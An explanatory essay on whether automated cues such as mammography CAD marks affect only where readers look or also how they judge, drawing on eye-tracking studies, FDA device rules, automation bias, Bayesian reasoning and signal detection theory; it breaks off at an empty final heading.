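# Can automated cues guide search without changing decisions?

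## What does it mean for a cue to affect search only?

In breast screening, a trained reader, usually a radiologist, examines a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Since 1998 readers have had software to help them. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the typical procedure. The reader interprets the images as usual, then switches on the tool, which marks parts of them. She checks whether any mark sits on something she overlooked and, if one does, revises her first assessment. If a mark falls on a faint white patch, the tool's designers want it only to draw her eyes there, leaving her to judge whether the patch looks like cancer. They hope to raise sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers recall, without lowering specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear.

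The mark is an example of a cue, a signal from an automated aid that points to a place or an item. Spelling checkers underline words, aids for air traffic controllers flag aircraft on a radar image, head-mounted displays outline objects in the wearer's view, and AI systems highlight passages in long texts. Designers often intend such aids to help only with search, which means finding and looking at the places where a target might be. The person is meant to make the decision, which means judging whether the thing found is a target and what to do about it. A search-only cue changes where people look but not how they judge what they see there. Critics argue that in complex tasks, where targets are often ambiguous, marks also change how people interpret what they find.

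The mark on the faint patch could draw the reader's eyes to a spot she would have skipped. It could make her look longer or more closely at a spot her eyes would have crossed anyway, so that she sees it better. Or it could change her judgement, so that she sees the patch as clearly as before but treats it as more suspicious because the software picked it out. In each case she recalls a woman she would otherwise have sent home, so a record of recalls alone cannot show which of the three happened.

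Eye tracking can reveal more about whether a cue affects only search. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, asked 20 students to look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. The students saw every display twice, once plain and once with a yellow square around each of the 24 letters, so the squares gave no hint about whether there was a T or where it was. The squares reduced misses, but only for the faintest targets. The recordings showed that they worked mainly by drawing the students' eyes to areas they had otherwise passed over. Shorter fixations (the pauses between eye movements) suggested that the students also processed the letters somewhat better once they looked at them, which Li and colleagues regard as a by-product. However, the task requires little judgement, because a T needs almost no interpretation once someone has seen it properly, whereas a mammogram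 is rarely so easy to interpret.

### Search, recognition and decision errors

Researchers in radiology have long sorted misses along these lines. Kundel, Nodine and their colleagues recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes the three types of error that came out of this work. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything of interest. In a decision error, the reader looks at the target for a long time or keeps returning to it, but still does not report it. About 30% of the missed nodules were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

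In a recognition error, a person looks at something without recognizing it. Drew and colleagues found a striking example in a study of chest CT, which produces a stack of X-ray slices through the body. They inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. According to Wu and Wolfe, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average.

The sorting depends on two cut-offs. Kundel and Nodine counted a nodule as looked at if a fixation fell within 2.8 degrees of it, as Brunyé and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. They then called the miss a recognition error if the fixation lasted less than 600 milliseconds and a decision error if it lasted longer. Both numbers are open to dispute. The area a person can usefully take in around a fixation varies with the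 target and its surroundings, and a wider radius turns some search errors into recognition errors. According to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021), different abnormalities also take different times to recognise, so a single time limit may misclassify some misses. The time limit doesn't affect the share of search errors, which depends on the radius.

Later estimates differ. Wolfe, in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), gives the traditional view as roughly equal shares of each error type in bone, breast and lung images, while Wu and Wolfe find proportions like the original ones in a variety of studies. The proportions differ more in three-dimensional imaging. The review *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (2019) reports relatively few decision errors in lung cancer screening with chest CT.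 In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. In breast tomosynthesis, which shows the breast as a stack of slices, missed tiny calcium deposits were split evenly between search and recognition errors, while missed masses were mainly recognition errors.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes a much higher share of radiologists' errors, 60–80%, to perception, meaning that the radiologist failed to identify an abnormality that was visible in retrospect. It attributes the other 20–40% to misinterpretation. But perceptual errors include both search and recognition errors, as Li and colleagues point out, so the 60–80% is not the share caused by failing to look in the right place. In an unknown proportion of these cases, the radiologist looked at the abnormality but did not recognize it.

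All this limits what a search-only cue can achieve. To report a target, a reader has to look at it, recognise it as something of note and judge it worth reporting:

P(report) = P(look) × P(recognise, given a look) × P(judge suspicious, given recognition)

A search-only cue directly raises only the first factor. On the original shares, even a perfect aid that marked every nodule would newly draw readers' eyes to only 30% of the missed nodules, and readers could still fail to recognise or report some of those. It would not directly help with the 45% that readers had already studied and passed over. Recognition errors fall between these two cases, because a cue may reduce them indirectly. If a mark keeps the reader looking until the nodule stands out from its background, she sees it better without changing her standard of judgement. This benefit depends on what she does after her eyes reach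 the nodule.

How much a cue can help by affecting search alone depends on the task, and in chest CT the potential gain is considerable. Diagnostic Imaging summarised a study in which radiologists searched on average only 26.7% of the lung tissue, and between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules came within their gaze, depending on the reader. At the low end of detection, a reader reported 47 of the 100 nodules that came within gaze; at the high end, a reader reported 103 of 124. If a cue had drawn both readers' eyes to all 157 nodules and changed nothing else, their totals would have risen from 47 to about 74 and from 103 to about 130. This assumes that the nodules they never looked at were no harder to recognise than the others, which may be generous. Both gains are substantial, but the weaker reader would still have missed more than half of the nodules.

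### Is finding the target the hard part?

Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues argue in *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant in chest radiography* (2011) that the emphasis on search is mistaken for chest X-rays. Experiments with briefly flashed X-rays in the 1970s showed that readers form an impression of the whole image almost immediately. Later eye-tracking work showed that abnormalities attract attention quickly, but that readers often do nothing further about them. Searching for longer seldom turns up anything new and may add errors. If interpretation is the main difficulty, software should help more by assessing suspicious spots than by pointing to them.

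To test this, Samulski and colleagues had six people read 223 chest X-rays without help and under two forms of assistance. In one, the software marked the most suspicious places without indicating how suspicious they were. In the other, it showed the level of suspicion for a place only when the reader asked about that place. Readers performed better with the software than without it. At low rates of false positives, they did better with the levels of suspicion than with the plain marks.

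The result is consistent with the argument but does not fully support it. It suggests that help with judging is useful, but help with finding could be useful too. The argument also relies on the rapid impressions of experts, and none of the six readers was a radiologist. Even experts' rapid impressions are limited. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists classified chest X-rays with about 70% accuracy after seeing them for a fifth of a second, but were nearly perfect with unlimited time. In another, radiologists who saw a mammogram for an instant could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but could not say where the abnormality was.

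The argument is therefore strongest for single flat images. Wu and Wolfe suspect that search errors make up a larger share of errors in three-dimensional scans, which clarify findings that look ambiguous in two dimensions but give the reader far more to search. They add that the right studies have not yet been done, and the results from the colon and from breast masses suggest that recognition can also become the main difficulty. Still, where decision errors dominate, a designer who wants the largest improvement has good reason to give up on cueing search alone and build an aid that also informs the decision.

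### The line between detection and diagnosis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, classifies software that helps find abnormalities (computer-aided detection, or CADe) separately from software that helps assess them (computer-aided diagnosis, or CADx). It has further categories for software that does both and for software that only sorts the queue of cases.

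| Category | Regulation (21 CFR) | What the software gives the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| CADe | 892.2070 | Marks or other signals that direct attention to parts of an image |
| CADx | 892.2060 | An assessment, such as the likelihood, type or severity of disease |
| CADe/x | 892.2090 | The location of a finding together with its characteristics |
| Triage | 892.2080 | A notice that an urgent image is waiting, with no location marked on it |

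Under the federal regulations (eCFR), a CADe device is not intended "to recommend diagnosis". Under FDA guidance of September 2022, software that marks lung nodules on a CT scan is a detection aid, but if it also gives a probability that each nodule is malignant, it goes beyond directing attention and counts as diagnostic. According to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025), the newer category combining detection and diagnosis has applied since May 2018, although the order itself took effect only in June 2025.

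The search-only idea also appears in instructions to users. The 1998 label of an early mammography device included a warning that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" if the device had failed to mark it. This makes sense if the device is purely a detection aid, because a reader who has already found something suspicious doesn't need a mark to point it out, and the lack of one should not count against what she sees. Alberdi and colleagues found signs that readers do use marks as diagnostic evidence. They doubt that the warning can work, because it can help only readers who are aware that they are using the marks this way.

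The agency has nonetheless continued to rely on labels and training. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (FDA, 2020) moved detection aids for mammography and several other uses from the agency's strictest device class to the middle one. When a commenter asked for periodic retraining of clinicians, the agency replied that it had identified the risk of misuse by physicians and that a label describing the intended user and the appropriate training would address it. It also declined to require data collection after marketing, partly because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years.

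These rules define an aid by its output and intended use. They do not require a manufacturer to show that readers judge a marked spot as they would have judged it unmarked. For CADe, the eCFR does require evidence that the device improves readers' performance on measures such as sensitivity and specificity. But an aid could meet that requirement even if it improved performance partly by swaying readers' judgements, rather than only by showing them where to look.

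A recent petition tested how firmly the agency holds to the distinction. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software, asked for a partial exemption from premarket notification, the procedure in which the agency checks that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the conditions listed in FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a manufacturer with one earlier clearance for a CADe, CADx or CADe/x device could have skipped notification for later products in any of the three categories if it had a plan for monitoring, transparency and training. Triage software would have needed an earlier clearance of its own kind. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* quotes the reasoning for the exemption, which was that the existing controls on the three categories were "largely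 aligned, with all the same key elements".

The agency refused on April 1, 2026. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it held that manufacturers cannot treat the three categories as interchangeable, because testing whether software detects something takes different methods from testing a diagnostic score for a finding the user has picked out. This supports the view that detection and diagnosis are separate tasks for the software, but it doesn't show whether the two kinds of aid have separate effects on the user.

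In refusing the petition, the agency also rejected its claim that radiologists, who look at the same images as the device, would readily notice changes to it that affected safety. The agency pointed out that in screening mammography, a physician often cannot tell a correct output from a false one without a biopsy. A reader who doubts a mark therefore often has no quick way to check it. This also makes ten years without reports less reassuring, since a reader wrongly reassured by a missing mark might never learn of the error.

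Harrison.ai responded in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the agency asks for the wrong evidence. It favours accepting tests of the software alone instead of costly studies in which many clinicians read many cases, arguing that clinicians routinely verify the software's output. This argument holds only if their verification is independent of that output, and tests of the software alone cannot establish that it is.

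### Automation bias

The danger is generally called automation bias, meaning errors that people make with an automated aid but would not have made without it. Mosier and colleagues introduced the term in a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight. They divided the errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid when it is wrong, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. Alberdi and colleagues apply both to mammography. A reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because the aid falsely marked a feature, and an error of omission by failing to recall a woman with cancer because the aid did not mark the cancer.

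People can make these errors even when they know the aid is sometimes wrong. In laboratory experiments by Skitka and colleagues, participants knew that their other instruments were completely reliable and that the automated aid was not, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. The term does not necessarily imply blame. Alberdi and colleagues use it for a family of changes in behaviour, some of which may be inevitable, and think that adjusting the aid may work better than calling for more discipline.

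Automation bias also covers more than changes in judgement. A reader who misses a cancer that the aid left unmarked may never have looked at that part of the breast, because the marks drew her elsewhere. Or she may have found the cancer, hesitated, and taken the missing mark as reassurance. Both are errors of omission, but only in the second case did the aid affect her decision about something she had seen. Errors of commission can be equally ambiguous. A false mark may cause a false alarm only by drawing her attention to a harmless spot that she would have called suspicious anyway, had she noticed it.

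## Why might a search cue be bound to affect the decision as well?

In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) reanalysed a British trial of a breast-screening aid and concluded that readers had apparently used its marks to assess features they had already noticed. This might only mean that readers should study the films more carefully before they look at the marks, but it might also mean that such an aid brings about "inescapable changes" in how readers decide. Alberdi and colleagues thus question whether readers could keep the marks out of their judgement if they tried, which regulators assume when they treat the misuse of marks largely as a matter for labels and training.

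### Three routes to a missed target

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how an aid could lead a person to miss a target that she would have caught alone. In the simplest case, a reader who has learned that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer may skim them. Or she may run out of time because she has to inspect and dismiss many false marks, and so miss the target without having relied on the aid.

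A reader may also use the marks as diagnostic evidence, giving them more weight than the designers intended. Readers in the British trial were not allowed to withdraw a recall after seeing the marks. A reader who withdrew one anyway because the suspicious patch had no mark would be breaking this rule, and she could notice that she was breaking it.

The remaining way the aid can affect her decisions is by raising her threshold, so that she demands stronger evidence than before to recall a woman for a finding the aid has not marked. This is harder to detect, because she can do it while following every instruction. Suppose she sees a borderline shadow and, without the aid, would recall the woman to be safe. With the aid, she knows that the marks are still to come, so she provisionally decides against recall. If a mark then appears on the shadow, she changes her decision to a recall, which the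 procedure allows. If no mark appears, her provisional decision stands, and the woman goes home because the aid did not mark the shadow. A log of her decisions would show nothing improper, because she never withdrew a recall.

The rule may even encourage this. It lets marks add recalls but never remove them, so a reader who wants to take reassurance from a missing mark can do so within the rule only by starting from "no recall". A designer might make readers record a provisional decision before they see the marks, to stop them from skimping on their search, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that this leaves the raised threshold unchanged and could worsen the time pressure.

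### When no mark means more than a mark

Some of this behaviour is what a rational decision maker would do, and Alberdi and colleagues accordingly call it "normative reliance". A small calculation shows why. Suppose a reader has studied a finding and gives it a 10% chance of being cancer. She knows that the aid marks 90% of cancers that look like this one, and 20% of benign findings that look like it. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise her estimate:

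odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the cue is when a cancer is present than when it is absent. For a mark it is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Her initial odds of 1 to 9 become 4.5 to 9, a chance of about 33%. For a missing mark the ratio is 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8, so the odds fall to 1 to 72, a chance of about 1.4%. The same result appears in a count of 1,000 such findings:

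| | Cancer | Benign | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Not marked | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A missing mark is stronger evidence than a mark, because it divides the odds by 8, whereas a mark multiplies them by only 4.5. The mark seems to matter more in percentage points, since it adds 23 and its absence takes away fewer than 9. The likelihood ratio is the better measure of strength, because a probability of 10% has little room to fall.

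Whether a mark or a missing mark is stronger evidence depends on how often the aid is wrong in each direction. If it marks a share *p* of cancers and a smaller share *q* of benign findings, a missing mark is the stronger evidence whenever *q*(1 − *q*) is greater than *p*(1 − *p*), that is, when *q* is closer to one half than *p* is. Detection aids tend to fit this pattern because their makers accept many false marks in order to miss few cancers. If the aid in the example marked only 5% of benign findings, a mark would instead be the stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of cancer by 18, while a missing mark would divide them by 9.5. Alberdi and colleagues make the same point, noting that when a large proportion of marks are false, a missing mark becomes more informative than a mark. Readers who followed the label's warning not to be dissuaded by a missing mark would therefore have disregarded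 the more informative of the aid's two signals.

Suppose the reader recalls any woman whose chance of cancer exceeds 5%. Unaided, the reader would recall all 1,000 women in the table. If she takes the marks into account, she recalls 270, finds 90 of the 100 cancers and spares 720 healthy women further tests. She does not recall the ten women with unmarked cancers, although she would have without the aid. These ten misses fit researchers' definition of automation bias, yet each decision was right given what the reader knew.

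*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) reaches the same conclusion with signal detection theory, in which a person reports a target when the evidence is stronger than a cutoff called the criterion. In one of the paper's examples, the person and the aid are equally good at telling targets from non-targets, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Working alone, the person should set her criterion at −0.69, on a scale where zero lies midway between a typical target and a typical non-target. She should lower it to −1.32 after an alert and raise it to 0.31 after no alert. Here too, the absence of an alert calls for the larger adjustment.

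A rational user of an informative aid therefore has two criteria, one for each output the aid can give. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, the gap between them, expressed as a ratio of likelihoods, depends only on how informative the aid is, so it doesn't shrink when the person is more skilled or when errors have worse consequences. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that, for any given target or non-target, the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

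### When a rational viewer ignores the cue

The 20% in the example is the share of benign findings *like this one* that the aid marks. Suppose that the software responds mainly to ragged edges, and that the reader has already seen this finding's ragged edge and allowed for it in her 10%. Among findings with such an edge, the aid might mark 90% of the cancers and also 90% of the benign ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and her estimate should stay at 10% whether or not a mark appears. A cue is neutral for a viewer when

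P(cue | target, what she has seen) = P(cue | no target, what she has seen)

A cue can separate cancers from benign findings very well across all mammograms and still be neutral for a reader who has already learned everything in the software's output from her own inspection. Because neutrality depends on what the reader has seen, the same mark may be neutral for an expert and informative for a trainee.

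Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a way to measure how far a signal falls short of neutrality. They define the marginal value of an AI signal as the value of the signal and the person's own information together, minus the value of the person's information alone. When an AI summarises the same X-ray that an expert has already read, they expect this to be close to zero, even if the AI would help a non-expert. In their model the person and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of clues, and the overlap between them is

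λ = clues that both the AI and the person use / all clues that the AI uses

Everything in the AI's signal is new to the person when λ = 0, but when λ = 1 the signal only restates information she already has, and it is neutral.

Whether a cue is neutral therefore depends heavily on the task. In the search for a letter T among Ls, a viewer who has looked properly at the T might be 99.9% sure of what it is. With the likelihood ratios from the mammography example, a mark would raise this to 99.98% and a missing mark would lower it to 99.2%. She would report a T in every case, so the cue can help only by getting her to look. With an ambiguous shadow, even a long look leaves her at 10%, so whether it is marked determines which side of the 5% threshold she ends up on.

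Marks on a medical image need not be neutral, even though the reader and the software examine the same image, because the reader gets less out of the image than it contains. Software can measure fine differences in texture that no eye can see, and a mark based on them remains informative even after the reader has looked as carefully as possible.

Researchers can estimate how much a signal adds by measuring the information it provides about the answer beyond what people's own decisions already contain. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies this method to a task in which the clues included flickering faces. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision-relevant information, while people's unaided decisions contained only about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their decisions still reached only about 30%,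 so they left much of the new information unused. People also relied on different clues from the AI's. The AI gave predictions rather than marks showing where to look, so the figures don't apply directly to search cues, but they show that an AI's output can be far from neutral for the people who use it.

A reader may also make the opposite mistake and not realise that a mark is neutral. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she will multiply her odds by 4.5 and arrive at 33%, although the right answer is still 10%. She has counted the ragged edge twice, once when she saw it and again when the software marked it. Economists call this correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in several kinds of judgement.

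Amin and colleagues show that the overall effect of an AI's signal equals its marginal value minus a penalty for using it wrongly. A neutral signal has no marginal value, so any response to it can only do harm. In their model, when the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even people who neglect correlation benefit from the AI. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. When overlap is high, assisting the person is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. A search cue may therefore affect people's decisions even when they have no good reason to respond to it.

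### What a viewer can infer from the choice of highlights

An aid that picks out a few facts from many, such as the key points in a job application or a patient's file, raises a related problem, because its choice can itself be informative. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case but can show a person only a few. They distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user takes in the highlighted facts and fills in the rest with her best guess, as though the selection had been arbitrary. A sophisticated user also considers why the algorithm chose these facts, and draws conclusions about the ones it left out. If *x* stands for the highlighted facts, their beliefs are

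naive: P(case | *x*)

sophisticated: P(case | *x*, and the algorithm chose to highlight *x*)

A designer who wants a cue to affect only search is in effect counting on naive users. But highlights that work well for one kind of user can fail the other. One of Guo and Spiess's examples, with numbers added here, has two hidden values. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one value. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated user who knows this rule can always work out both values. If she sees that the first value is 0, for instance, the sum must be odd, so the second value is 9. A naive user who sees the same 0 can only guess the average for the second value, 4.5. Her mean squared error across all four combinations is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed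 her the second value.

The reverse can also happen. If each value is either 0 or 9, always showing the first value is an optimal policy for a naive user. The same policy leaves a sophisticated user with a mean squared error of 20.25, which a coded choice like the one above would reduce to zero.

Guo and Spiess also tried highlighting on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. They described each home by 44 features, including its market value, which the algorithm could not reveal. A simulated naive user knew the averages and correlations across all homes, saw the highlighted features of one home, and estimated its value and its other features. The table shows the user's error, scaled so that the error with no highlights is 1.

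| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen features led to better estimates than all 43. When the algorithm could show any number of features, stopping once the next would have increased the error, it showed a median of 25 and reduced the error to 0.13. It did this by testing each feature against the home's actual value, which let it leave out true facts that would have made the estimate less accurate. An aid in real use would not have the actual value, so its gains would probably be smaller.

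The exercise also shows that a cue can shape a user's conclusion without changing how she judges what she sees. The naive user inferred nothing from the choice of highlights and interpreted each fact as she would have without them. Her final estimate still depended on which facts the algorithm showed her.

Guo and Spiess then simulated a user who did infer something from the algorithm's choice of highlights. With three highlights per home, her error on a fresh set of artificial homes, drawn from their statistical model, was 0.23, against 0.27 for the naive user. On the real homes she did slightly worse than the naive user, at 0.26 against 0.25. Guo and Spiess attribute this to a mismatch between their model and real housing. Inferring something from a highlight helps only if the user correctly understands why the algorithm chose it, and the user of a commercial aid may have no way to find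 out.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive users, partly because finding the best highlights for sophisticated users is NP-hard, even when the algorithm can show only one feature. No known method solves such problems efficiently when they are large. The exercise involved no human participants, so it doesn't show which kind of user is more common, but they expect real people to be a mixture.

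### Should readers use what a mark tells them?

An instruction to ignore an informative cue makes decisions worse than they could be. Alberdi and colleagues say it could be "normatively incorrect" to ask readers not to let a mark or its absence affect their judgement. In the mammography example, a reader who obeyed would recall 720 more healthy women to find ten more cancers. Some people would accept that trade-off, but the reader in the example, whose threshold is 5%, would not. Alberdi and colleagues suggest it might be better to teach readers a rule of thumb that gives missing marks about the right weight.

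But the right weight is hard to know. The reader in the example assumed that the aid misses 10% of cancers that look like the one in front of her. If 10% is the average for all cancers, it may be far too low for a subtle one, since in the British trial the aid tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. Suppose the aid marks only 40% of cancers this subtle. A missing mark then lowers the chance of cancer from 10% to 7.7%, and she should still recall the woman. If she uses the 10% average miss rate instead, she gets 1.4% and sends her home. Her arithmetic is correct, but the wrong miss rate leads her to a mistake in the kind of case where a second opinion would have been most useful.

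Another reason to keep the marks out of the decision is that a human check is more useful when its errors are independent of the machine's. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand, with a clinician and an AI who each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the clinician flags patients only because the AI has flagged them, the chance stays at 6.5%. An independent reader also offers some protection against failures that nobody has measured, such as software that performs worse on images from a new scanner. The likelihood ratio of a mark is then unknown, so a reader who uses the mark can't know how much weight to give it.

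Independence has this value only if the two opinions are later combined. If a second reader or a fixed rule will compare the first reader's verdict with the software's, it makes sense for her to leave the marks out of her verdict, because the comparison will take them into account. If her decision is final, ignoring the marks discards the evidence they contain.

The size of this loss depends on how good the aid is. Meyer and Kuchar use discriminability (d′), a measure of how well a person or an aid tells targets from non-targets, to calculate the best result a person and a simple alert can achieve together.

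| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best possible d′ together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

A person who ignores the weak aid loses very little, but if she trusts it too much, she can do worse than she would alone. With the strong aid, the greater risk is ignoring it, which halves her performance, while her own judgment adds little to the aid's. These are upper limits because they assume independent errors. The advice to ignore the marks when deciding is therefore sensible for a weak aid, but following it sacrifices more performance as aids improve. In a model by Amin and colleagues, if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI working alone eventually does better than the person it assists.

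### From rational to unavoidable

The Bayesian argument shows that a reader who wants to make the best decisions *should* respond to a cue that is not neutral, but not that she has to. She might accept somewhat worse decisions for the sake of independence and stick to a rule against using the marks when she decides. The claim that she couldn't follow this rule even if she tried is a psychological one.

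Alberdi and colleagues give some reasons why a search cue might be bound to affect the decision. Much of an expert's skill lies in recognising patterns by rules she can't put into words, so she may come to rely on the marks without realising it, and her reactions to a missing mark may be involuntary. Experience may not prevent this, because it teaches her that the aid is fallible but also that the areas it leaves unmarked are usually harmless. In the 2009 paper, they conclude that some of the mechanisms may be inherent in how people react to cues and alarms, and so "cannot be effectively shut off".

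All of this is plausible but remains conjecture. The British trial compared the same readers with and without the aid, so it could not show whether they could have disregarded the marks if they had tried. The laboratory results that Meyer and Kuchar review are mixed. In a simulated production task, people kept responding to a warning light even when its colour was unrelated to the system's state. A rational viewer would have ignored it, so some influence evidently persists without good reason. But when warnings were valid, people generally responded less than they should have, and they responded more to more informative warnings. Because the response varies with how informative the warning is, it is not a fixed reflex. Training or design may be able to weaken it, though these experiments don't show that anything can remove it.

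Readers may change their threshold for a reason that involves no psychological weakness. Alberdi and colleagues observe that a screening programme can cope with only so many recalls. Suppose a service can follow up 50 women in every 1,000, and its readers already recall that many. They then start to use an aid that affects only their search. It shows them findings they used to overlook, and by their usual standard they would now recall ten more women. To stay within the limit, they have to become stricter and stop recalling some women they would have recalled before. This would happen even if every mark were neutral, because the pressure comes from the number of findings, not from any information in the marks about them. The effect occurs only where the limit is binding, and a service can avoid it if it can follow up more women or finds another way to cut false recalls.

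## How can an experiment tell a change in perception from a change in decision?

If readers in a trial report more targets when an aid marks the images, they may be seeing targets they would otherwise have missed, or they may have become more willing to call doubtful things targets. A first check is to count their false alarms, the non-targets they report as targets. False alarms will also rise if readers have only become more willing to report, but need not rise if they are seeing better.

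Signal detection theory turns this check into a calculation. The evidence for a target varies from one inspection to the next, because images and nervous systems are noisy, and non-targets sometimes produce more of it than targets do. In the simplest version, targets and non-targets produce bell curves of equal width. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion (c) is the position of the viewer's cutoff for reporting a target, relative to the point midway between them. An experimenter can calculate both from the share of targets reported (the hit rate) and the share of non-targets reported (the false-alarm rate):

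d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the viewer leans towards "no target", and a negative c means she leans towards "target".

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
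| With the aid | 80% | 16% | 1.84 | 0.08 |
| With the aid, had false alarms not risen | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

With the aid in this example, hits rise from 70% to 80%, but almost all of this gain comes from a greater willingness to report targets, since false alarms also rise, d′ barely moves and c falls sharply. Had false alarms stayed at 10%, d′ would have risen to 2.12. c would still have fallen, even though the reader demanded exactly as much evidence as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when targets become easier to see. Researchers therefore need to check a change in c against the false-alarm rate before interpreting it as a change in the reader's standards.

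*Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* (Bang and Rahnev, 2017) explains that a real change in c is ambiguous too. A reader who expects cancer might need less whiteness before she calls a patch suspicious, or the expectation might make every patch look slightly whiter to her, whether or not it is cancer. Both changes raise hits and false alarms in the same way. Signal detection theory gives only the position of the cutoff relative to the viewer's internal responses, so without a direct measure of those responses, nobody can tell whether the cutoff or the responses moved. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) makes the same point. This ambiguity is only a limited problem for the question of search-only cues, because either change would alter how the reader judges a patch she has already looked at.

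### Why a higher d′ need not mean better sight

A rise in d′ looks like evidence of better vision, but it can also come from having fewer places to watch. Suppose that a target may appear in any one of *m* places. The viewer takes the strongest signal from any of them and reports a target if it exceeds a threshold *t*. Signals from empty places average 0, the signal from a target averages *d*, and all of them vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(*t*) is the share of empty-place signals that fall below *t*, then

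false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)^*m*

hit rate = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*) × Φ(*t*)^(*m* − 1)

When there is no target, the viewer avoids a false alarm only if the signals from all *m* places stay below the threshold, so each extra place gives noise another chance to fool her. With *d* and *t* both at 1.5, the results are:

| Places monitored | Hits | False alarms | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
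| 4 | 59% | 24% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

A cue that rules out three of the four places raises d′ from 0.94 to 1.5, although the viewer sees no better at any of them. It also raises c, although her threshold stays at 1.5. The hit rate falls because some hits without the cue were lucky. Of that 59% hit rate, about 9 percentage points came from trials in which the target's own signal stayed below the threshold and noise at another place triggered the report. Asking the viewer to point to the target would have exposed many of these lucky hits.

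Something similar happens in clinical eye tests that measure the faintest light a person can detect at each point of the visual field. In *The Effect of Attentional Cueing and Spatial Uncertainty in Visual Field Testing*, Phu, Kalloniatis and Khuu (2016) told six observers where to expect the light. The observers' measured contrast sensitivity for the smallest lights improved by about 2 decibels away from the centre of vision, enough to detect a light more than a third dimmer. Having fewer places to monitor could explain the improvement, though the observers may also have processed the light better once they knew where to attend.

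Unlike the cue in the calculation, a detection aid doesn't rule out any location for certain, so a reader who raises d′ by ignoring unmarked locations will miss any targets there.

An informative cue can also raise d′ by supplying evidence of its own. For example, a reader with a d′ of 1 might use an aid that marks 80% of targets and 20% of non-targets, with errors unrelated to hers. The marks don't improve her eyesight, but she lowers her cutoff by half a standard deviation for marked findings and raises it by the same amount for unmarked ones.

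| Findings | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the aid | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| All, with the aid | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Marked only | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Unmarked only | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The aid's whole benefit came from the reader's decisions, but this is visible only in separate calculations for marked and unmarked findings. An experimenter who compared only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that she saw better with the aid and had not changed her criterion. An aid may therefore have a large effect on decisions even when a trial reports better overall accuracy and no overall shift towards recall.

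### Does attention improve the signal or change its weight?

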